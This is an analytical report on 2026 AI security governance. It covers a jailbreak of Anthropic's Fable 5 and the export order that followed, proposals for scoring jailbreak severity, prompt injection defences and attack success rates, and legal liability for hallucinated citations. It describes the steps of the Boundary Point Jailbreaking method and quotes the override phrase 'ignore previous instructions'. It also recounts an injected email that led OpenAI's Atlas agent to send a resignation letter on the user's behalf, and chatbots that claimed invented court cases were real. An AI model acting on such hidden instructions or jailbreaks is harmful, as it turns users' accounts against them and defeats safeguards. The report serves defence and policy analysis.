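That figure applies only to one technique. Even there, the protection would be modest against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and it looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

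Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 is a little strange, because Anthropic says that model could find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene, a user blocked by the classifier may still get much the same help. The rerouting makes sense if the aim is to withhold only what Fable 5 can do and other models can't, but it makes less sense as a response to a cyber weapon.

To show what the classifiers are for, Anthropic published four categories of cyber use in early July:

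| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
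| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Most of what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 belongs in the third row, if Anthropic's experiment was sound. The exploit demonstration is harder to place. Anthropic puts exploit development in the second row and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, without stating an exception for easy ones. Yet it described the whole episode as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". The demonstration may well have been harmless, since Haiku 4.5 could write it too, but by Anthropic's own list the safeguards should have blocked it.

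Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only harmless behaviour that is blocked as a safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, so an attacker had to get through more harmless behaviour before reaching anything dangerous.

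A wider margin also blocks more harmless requests. As an invented example, suppose that users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. With a narrow margin, a classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. A wide margin raises those figures to 99% and 5%.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 950 | 990 |
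| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| Share of blocked requests that were harmful | 8.7% | 1.9% |

The wide margin stops 40 more harmful requests and blocks 39,960 more harmless ones, or 999 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. It is worth having only if missing one harmful request is worse than interrupting 999 harmless ones. That is clearly so if the harmful request would help somebody shut down a hospital, but it may not be if a free scanner would find the same flaw. If only 100 of the million requests were harmful, the wide margin would block 9,999 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stopped.

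Engineers can measure how often a classifier misses attacks and how often it flags harmless requests, but those rates don't determine how many interruptions are acceptable to prevent one missed attack. Anthropic made that choice for all its users when it set the margin, and after the export order it accepted still more interruptions. It acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging, but its announcement gives no figure to compare with the 99%. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article on the episode, reports that a classifier sent a conversation to Opus 4.8 while the writer was using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks.

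### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was, and knowing that one existed told them little. The UK AI Security Institute had already jailbroken Fable 5 before the launch, in single exchanges within hours and in longer agent tasks within days, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

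The institute had also published a powerful new method in February, called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. An attacker usually learns only that a model refused, not how close the attempt came. To get a more informative score, the attacker distorts a batch of harmful requests with random noise and measures the share that get through. The attacker then revises the wording of the attack to raise this score while gradually removing the noise, until the undistorted requests get through as well.

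Resilient Cyber recounts that Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. If some jailbreaks will always exist, governments and companies need to know which ones deserve an emergency response.

Anthropic therefore drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

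| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
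| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The four scores are added to give a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors may raise the level if they think the sum understates the danger, for instance because no repair is likely soon, but they may not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many offensive tasks as an example of CJS-4, and a database attack from common tutorials as an example of CJS-0.

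One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used by a great many Java programs. If a jailbreak had let a model discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbroken model does the same thing today, the gain is zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

The score for Amazon's report would have depended on whose description was right. Anthropic said other models could do everything in the report, which would make the capability gain zero and the jailbreak CJS-0. Officials said the jailbreak opened the full abilities of Mythos 5, so it would have scored near the top on both capability gain and breadth. The scale could not have settled this by itself, but it would have made clear that the first experiment should be to give the same tasks to other models. Somebody needed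 to do this before the order went out, and Anthropic reported doing so only afterwards.

Anthropic's scale gives the incident a zero, which is also convenient for Anthropic. That doesn't make the scale wrong, since it is sensible to ask what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing options. But as Resilient Cyber points out, it will be hard to build trust in a scale that belongs to the companies whose models it grades. The newsletter would prefer a scale run by a body with wider membership, such as the security non-profit OWASP. Its author also has an interest in the matter, having helped found OWASP's rival scoring project.

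In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. The Forum is a natural place for a shared scale because, as one of its reports noted in February, every member has published a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. A common system should spare researchers from translating between companies' scales, but it leaves developers in charge of the standard by which others judge them.

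### Is a severity score a measurement?

Parts of a severity score are technical measurements. Testers can count how many attempts a jailbreak needs and how many tasks it works on, and they can check whether weaker models produce the same output.

Capability gain is harder to measure because it depends on what an attacker could have done without the model, so researchers often have to ask experts to estimate it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how much AI would help attackers in one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. The experts varied widely in how confident they were, and a single digit on a scale does not show that uncertainty.

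Other parts are choices that no experiment could settle. One is to add the axes, which gives a point of discoverability the same weight as a point of capability gain. Someone also has to decide where to divide the levels and when to use the discretion to raise a score.

The choice of baseline matters most. Anthropic compares a jailbreak with what widely available tools can do, including other AI models. If those models are poorly defended, their abilities are widely available too. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of developing a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24 for cyber requests. If assessors include a jailbroken Grok's abilities in the baseline, one company's neglect lowers the severity rating of jailbreaks at every other company, but if they leave those abilities out, they will treat some help as rare when an attacker can get it for very little money.

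A moving baseline can also hide a growing danger. If every leading model could write sophisticated exploits and had weak safeguards, each new jailbreak would score zero because attackers could get the same help elsewhere, even as the total number of attacks rose. The score indicates how urgently a company should repair a particular flaw, but tracking whether the public is safer requires a different measure.

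The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), on which Anthropic modelled its jailbreak scale, has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. Its basic scores leave out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether the affected machine matters. Resilient Cyber cites research that found fixing flaws by CVSS score alone was no better than picking them at random. The US cybersecurity agency has since stopped using the scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. A jailbreak score has the same weakness, because a bypassed customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than a bypassed agent that controls a company's servers.

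A severity score is therefore a policy judgement that draws on technical measurements. It is still worth having as long as its makers publish the measurements separately, so that others can weigh them differently.

### A process for the next jailbreak

While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed that the government make these judgements through a standing process. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would meet model developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead. They would also receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on models from across the industry. These tests would have addressed the central dispute about Amazon's report.

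The two agencies would then judge severity on four axes. Three of them, universality, "unlocks" and diffusion, roughly correspond to Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks that an agent carries out by itself. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth but should, because a serious cyberattack usually takes many steps.

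Finally, the government would match its response to the jailbreak's severity. The responses, from mildest to strongest, are a patch for the jailbreak, broader repairs to the safeguards, access only for people with a verified identity, and a public shutdown. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. In June it went almost directly to a shutdown over a jailbreak whose severity was still in dispute.

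When the controls ended, Anthropic committed to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, devote staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry. It also said that strong regulation should eventually make such rules binding on all leading developers. Days before the order, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

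*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by early August the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which the president had ordered on 2 June. Both the framework and Anthropic's commitments depend on goodwill. A developer that declines to take part breaks no rule, so the government has the same choice it had in June between asking developers to cooperate and using export law.

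### The four questions

Amazon's report was new evidence that may have prompted the export order, but relations between Anthropic and the government were already hostile. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but an unpublished report could not persuade people who suspected it was, especially since the government reportedly planned no similar controls on comparable models. Both sides had reasons to settle. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

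The Commerce Department could force a shutdown, but only Anthropic could repair the classifier, and the export order barred some of Anthropic's own staff from the model. The pressure may have made the repair faster or broader, but the government could have asked for it without an export order if it and Anthropic had shared the evidence first.

Nobody has shown that *measured harm* fell. The only published result is the block rate for one technique, and there is no public evidence that anyone used that technique in an attack. The drawbacks are easier to see. Users everywhere lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks, including people who were using it to find and fix flaws in their own software, and those who came back got more false alarms.

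Measurement improved. CAISI tested the safeguards, Anthropic opened its channel for reports of cyber jailbreaks, and FAR.AI included Fable 5 in its July comparison. But Amazon's report and CAISI's results are still not public, so outsiders can't check whether the jailbreak justified the order.

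## Prompt injection: from a flaw to be fixed to a risk to be managed

Suppose you ask an AI assistant to summarise your unread email. One message is a garden centre newsletter that ends with an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to start with a joke about tulips. You can't see the instruction, but the assistant reads it along with everything else and starts your summary with a tulip joke.

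This prompt injection is harmless, but the same trick can do damage when the assistant can act as well as write. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has an agent that clicks and types on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that OpenAI found in its own testing. An email in the user's inbox told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter.

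In a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker, but in a prompt injection the user is the victim, which is why bug bounties that exclude jailbreaks often accept prompt injections. Most people accept that prompt injection is a fault in the product, but disagree about whether engineers can ever remove it and who should bear the risk if they can't.

### The database flaw behind the name

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and alludes to SQL injection, a much older flaw in websites. SQL is a language in which programs give commands to databases. A shop's website might look up a customer's orders like this:

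`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Ann'`

A careless programmer builds this command by pasting whatever the visitor typed between the quotation marks. A visitor who types `Ann' OR 'a'='a` closes the quotation early and adds a condition:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Ann' OR 'a'='a'`

Since "a" always equals "a", the database returns everybody's orders.

The remedy for SQL injection is a parameterised query. The programmer writes the command with a blank in it, `customer = ?`, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command without the text, so it treats the text only as a customer name to search for, even if the text contains SQL commands.

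This fix is complete wherever programmers use it, but they were slow to adopt it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after people first described them. *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, in The Record, names Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims.

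### One stream of text

A language model has no equivalent of the blank. It receives the developer's instructions, your request and the garden centre's newsletter as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token.

Developers can put markers around the newsletter and train the model to treat the text between them only as information. David C notes that Microsoft found that marking outside text makes injections harder. But a marker only influences the model's prediction, whereas a database cannot run the contents of a blank as a command. Filters that look for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" are weaker still, because an attacker can keep rewording the phrase.

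Injection is also harder to prevent in assistants than in databases because emails, unlike customers' names, often contain legitimate requests. If you tell an assistant to deal with your inbox and your manager has written to ask for a later meeting, you want the assistant to move the meeting. Even a model that could perfectly tell your words from other people's would still have to judge which of their requests to carry out.

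### The confusable deputy

On 8 December 2025 the NCSC published David C's argument that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous, because it leads security engineers to expect a similar fix. He thinks there is a good chance nobody will ever find one. He would rather treat prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few privileges tricks a more privileged program into using its powers for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable".

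Prompt injection leaves a residual risk, which the organisation using the model has to manage. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can do anything the model's tools allow, and to limit those tools with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement. Organisations should also log what the model does, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed ones may give a warning. A language model may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

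The argument convincingly shows that, as long as instructions and data share one stream, nobody can promise that a model will never confuse them. It is a much weaker guide to how often the confusion will happen. A model that obeyed one hidden instruction in a billion would still be inherently confusable, but most organisations would let it read their email. The NCSC's conclusion therefore depends partly on failure rates, which have changed a great deal since December 2025.

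### OpenAI's comparison with scams

Two weeks after the NCSC's article, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up secrets or money), and wrote that it will probably never be completely solved. The company hoped to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive, and eventually to make its agent as trustworthy as a competent, security-aware colleague.

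The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* called OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams misleading. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, and training can help people resist them, whereas prompt injection exploits the design of the model, which only its developer can change. On this view, the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that people should accept gullible agents because humans are gullible too.

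The Decoder is right about who can act, since a user can't see white text on a white page or retrain the model. But most of OpenAI's article is about technical work. The company used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from its successes and failures, to train a language model to attack its agent. The attacker could try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and revise the attack before committing to it. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks that had worked. The Decoder itself reports that after the update, the agent noticed the email about resigning and asked the user what to do.

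Comparing agents to people who fall for scams doesn't have to put the burden on the victim. Banks limit transfers and email providers filter messages because they know some customers will be fooled. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the comparison to human employees in March 2026. A sensible employer wouldn't give a gullible clerk unrestricted access to the company's account, and the same reasoning supports the NCSC's advice about limiting tools.

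Some outside experts thought OpenAI had neglected this. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that automated attacks can catch obvious failures but don't fix the underlying problem. In his view, AI browsers give authority to a system designed without strong isolation or clear permissions.

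### Taking permissions away from the agent

The simplest permission rule came from an exchange on X between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which David C quotes with approval. Under this rule, when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to those that person would have. You wouldn't let a stranger send email from your account, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. The rule doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, but it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", in words The Record quotes from the same discussion.

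CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, is meant to sacrifice less usefulness for security. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts details such as a date or an address. Ordinary software then runs the program and checks where each piece of information may go. This restores much of the protection that parameterised queries provide, because the system sets the commands before outside text can affect them.

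Microsoft's FIDES design has a similar aim. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, it uses information flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. Microsoft intends it to block hidden instructions by fixed rules, without relying on a model to spot them.

So the claim that no technical fix exists is too strong. Nobody can make a model read safely with certainty, but engineers can limit what happens after it misreads. The price is autonomy, as the email assistant illustrates:

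| What the assistant may do after reading outside email | What a hidden instruction can still achieve | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Anything the user could do | Resign for the user, forward tax documents, send money | Nothing |
| Any action the user approves | Harmful actions that the user approves by mistake | Time and attention |
| Only steps planned before it read the email | Wrong details within those steps, or a false summary | Tasks in which the email determines the next step |
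| Only show text to the user | A false summary | All automatic actions |

How much autonomy an agent loses under the approach in the third row depends on its work. An assistant that files invoices in a fixed folder loses very little. One told by its owner to "do whatever my accountant's email asks" loses nearly all of it, since it can't make the plan until it has read the email. For agents of that kind, saying that prompt injection "cannot be fixed" does mean that it cannot be fixed without giving up autonomy.

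Some systems would remain vulnerable even if the model had no tools. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides an instruction in their CV to approve the application. The model can do harm without any dangerous permissions, because the harm is the bad score. The recruiter can have a person check the scores, which gives up much of the saved labour, or accept that the model will sometimes favour candidates who cheat.

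### How often attacks succeed

If a developer can't guarantee safety, the failure rate matters, and a low rate can seem safer than it is. As with the repaired Fable 5 classifier, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 independent attempts, and about a 63% chance in 100.

Real attempts are not independent. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with strong attacks in 2025, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates after one, ten and 100 attempts. The middle column below shows the rates we would expect if attempts were independent, calculated from the success rate after one attempt.

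| Attempts | Predicted success if independent | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The likely reason is that an agent may be easy to fool in one task and almost impossible to fool in another, so repeated attempts soon succeed in the easy cases and keep failing in the hard ones. VentureBeat reports an extreme example from February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, with extended thinking switched on, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%. A company that wants to know its own risk therefore needs figures for the kind of work its agents do.

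An attacker can also target many people once instead of one person many times. If a million agents read a criminal's poisoned email and 1% obey it, there are 10,000 victims, none of whom saw earlier failed attempts that might have warned them.

By late 2026 the rates were much lower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the model in September, gives results from two tests. The Claude figures come from *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, The Decoder's article about the model Anthropic released in July.

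| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | 0.21% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 8.5% | 27.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% | 5.5% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

OpenAI's own test shows the biggest improvement, a 94% drop in failures, but it is also the most favourable to Astra because OpenAI used the same family of automated attackers to train and test the model. Gray Swan's attacks are a better guide to what an outsider might achieve. They cover coding, tool use and computer use, with aims such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments. The two companies may not have used exactly the same set of attacks, so it is safer to compare each model with its predecessor than with its rival.

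In the most striking result, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios when it ran with Auto Mode, a feature that scans incoming material for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder, which had called prompt injection a possible showstopper for AI agents seven months earlier, now suggested that Anthropic might have solved it for browsers. Without Auto Mode, however, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time. The rate for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 without Auto Mode was 0.93%, so a more capable model isn't automatically harder to fool.

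If the scenarios are a fair sample, zero in 129 is also compatible with a real rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. PromptArmor, a security company, says its own attacks still succeed against leading models from every provider. Its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and so has an interest in finding ones that work, but longer tasks may reveal failures that shorter ones miss.

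Better defenses against one route of prompt injection can also leave another open. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. It also reports a weakness, which Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) describes as worse resistance to malicious instructions in text that people paste in themselves. Software can label a web page it fetched as outside material. But when an employee copies a paragraph from a suspicious email into the chat, it arrives by the same route as the employee's own words.

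### What companies ask of users and administrators

In December 2025 OpenAI advised Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites unless a task requires an account, to check carefully before confirming an action such as a purchase, and to give specific instructions instead of telling the agent to do whatever seems necessary. According to Nolan, the browser also has a "Watch mode" in which users explicitly approve sensitive actions.

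Of the precautions OpenAI recommends to users, logging out is the best because it takes permissions away. An agent that isn't logged in to your bank can't send your money anywhere, even if you don't notice the attack. Giving specific instructions is much weaker protection. In OpenAI's demonstration, the user specifically asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI does say that its advice doesn't eliminate the risk.

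OpenAI tested whether its models cause fewer unintended outcomes, such as data leaks, when a policy tells them when to stop and ask the user for confirmation. The models did realistic office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, both with and without the policy. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% and all unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. For GPT-6 Astra, the overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and data leaks didn't fall.

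These tests cover more kinds of accidents than prompt injection, but they suggest that asking the user helps most when the model is weak. They also involve a policy that OpenAI gives the agent as written instructions. A hidden instruction might lead the agent to ignore such a policy, but it would have no effect on a payment system that requires the user's approval.

Administrators have more power than individual users because they can decide which accounts and tools an agent gets. The NCSC's advice on permissions and logging is mostly for them and for developers who build products on a model. Some of the model makers' figures also depend on settings, so a company that runs Opus 5 without Auto Mode shouldn't expect the zero reported in Anthropic's browser test. If the company adopts Opus 5.5, it has to warn its staff about pasting in text from outside, because the model got worse at handling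 such text.

### The four questions

New evidence and incentives encouraged companies to treat prompt injection as a risk to manage. Three years of attempted repairs had produced nothing like the parameterised query, the standard defence against SQL injection, and the NCSC had a good explanation of why. But OpenAI had launched Atlas only two months before it compared the problem to scams, and a company that already sells an agent has an obvious reason to describe the remaining danger as acceptable.

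Developers remained responsible for training models and building safeguards, but organisations that deploy agents also gained duties, which they can meet by restricting permissions and keeping logs. Ordinary users can stay logged out, but expecting them to catch attacks they can't see is unreasonable.

Successful attacks in tests fell sharply after December 2025, so calling the risk permanent did not stop engineers from reducing it. It is not known whether *measured harm* fell, because none of these tests counts real victims. The Record mentions a real attack that stole secrets through GitHub's Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. If companies give agents more accounts and money to handle, total losses could rise even as each agent becomes harder to attack.

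Developers measured prompt injection more after they stopped promising a complete fix. Their system cards now report attack success rates over repeated attempts, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publish results on attacks from an outside firm. But OpenAI retired two of its older tests, saying that recent models almost never failed them.

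## Hallucination: from model error to the user's duty to check, and back to training

Researchers studied hallucination as a fault in text-generating programs before most people had used a chatbot. A hallucinating model may contradict material the user gave it, as when a summary changes a date, or it may contradict facts about the outside world. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model invented a different title, and two also named the wrong university.

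Engineers can reduce hallucinations by training a model on people's ratings of its answers, letting it look things up before answering, or having it answer twice and comparing the results. None of these methods has eliminated hallucinations.

Companies released the models anyway, with warnings. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it admitted that the chatbot sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, and explained that training it to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. OpenAI later added a warning under the chat box that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Other chatbots carry similar notices. Google also left hallucinations out of its bug bounty.

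Engineers kept working on hallucination, but users were now expected to check the answers too. This is difficult because people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and a hallucination reads just like a correct answer.

### Lawyers' duty to check

Lawyers were the first profession to learn what checking a chatbot's output involved. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over an injury. The brief cited six nonexistent court decisions that ChatGPT had generated. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was. Mata's lawyers stood by the decisions even after the airline's lawyers said they couldn't find them.

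Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The phrase comes from a federal rule that makes lawyers vouch for the legal basis of whatever they sign. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. He needed no new rule to punish the lawyers because they had failed to check the AI's work and then failed to own up.

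The American Bar Association took the same approach in July 2024. Its Formal Opinion 512 applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI, including competence, confidentiality, honesty towards courts and supervision of staff. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, but some courts have since written a duty to check into their own rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Langham (2026), writing for Maryland's bar association, tells lawyers to treat AI output as a draft from a first-day clerk, although AI is more likely than a clerk to invent cases.

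Penalties vary widely. In LeTennier, a New York appeal, a lawyer filed papers with 23 fake citations, many of them after learning of the problem, and argued that 90% of the citations were accurate. The court imposed a $5,000 penalty for the invented material, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts removed a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs. But the federal appeals court in Chicago only told a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", over the objection of a judge who wanted sanctions, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*.

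Even a careful lawyer can check with an unreliable tool. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. Lawyers can check safely only by reading the decision itself.

### Have sanctions reduced the filings?

The best count comes from a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem. It lists court decisions in cases where somebody relied on material that AI had invented, usually fake citations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 cases in late November 2026.

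| Period | Cases |
|---|---|
| Before 2026 (the total minus the figures below) | 944 |
| January to March 2026 | 462 |
| April to June 2026 | 435 |
| July to September 2026 | 376 |
| October to late November 2026 | 117 |

Sanctions didn't stop the early growth. Newspapers around the world covered the Mata case in 2023, yet about 90% of the 712 decisions in the database at the end of 2025 were issued that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

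The number then seems to have fallen by 19% between the first and third quarters of 2026. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and told Robert that "hallucinations are mostly a technical issue". If he is right, engineers did more than judges to reduce fake citations.

But part of the fall may be due to delay, because decisions can take months to reach the database. The database held 712 cases at the end of 2025. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, it now holds 944 from before 2026, so late additions have raised that total by about a third. A similar increase would bring the third quarter of 2026 to around 500, though the first two quarters may still grow too.

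But use of AI has also grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates (student trainees) said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If more filings involve AI and the number of bad ones is steady, the share of AI-assisted filings that go wrong has fallen. Changes in detection and reporting also affect the count. Courts and opposing lawyers now know to look for fake citations, so some of the growth in 2025 must reflect better detection, and judges who see such filings every month may no longer write about each one.

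Professional discipline also doesn't apply to most of the people involved. Most of the American cases involve people who represent themselves, according to an analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025). They have no licence to lose and little reason to have heard of Mata or Opinion 512. Many use a chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer, so they are unlikely to have access to a good legal database either. Pfefferkorn calls it a scandal that the tools have failed so many of them.

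Fake citations may also be giving way to errors that are harder to catch. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which lawyers found invented quotations in their opponents' brief. The opponents admitted to using AI without verifying the citations, then filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. Software can easily tell whether a case exists, but somebody has to read the case to see that a brief misdescribes it.

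*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 citations that AI had invented. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction. Yin's method finds errors whether or not anyone complained, whereas Charlotin can list only those a judge noticed and wrote about. A similar audit of court filings would settle most of these questions. Until somebody does one, there is no good evidence that sanctions have reduced the total, although they have surely made some lawyers more careful.

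### Who answers for a false statement

A lawyer who cites a fake case in a court filing has broken a duty to the court. It is less clear who should be held responsible when a chatbot misleads a customer or falsely accuses someone of a crime, and courts have given very different weight to warnings that a chatbot's output may be wrong.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small claim in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt could have followed a link in its answer to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of a company's website less than another, and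 awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The link was the closest thing to a warning in the case, and it did not excuse the airline. The tribunal never learned how the chatbot worked, so the mistake may not have been a language model's hallucination, but the same reasoning would apply to one.

The warning mattered much more in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) explains that a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit about firearms. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a fictitious summary that accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost.

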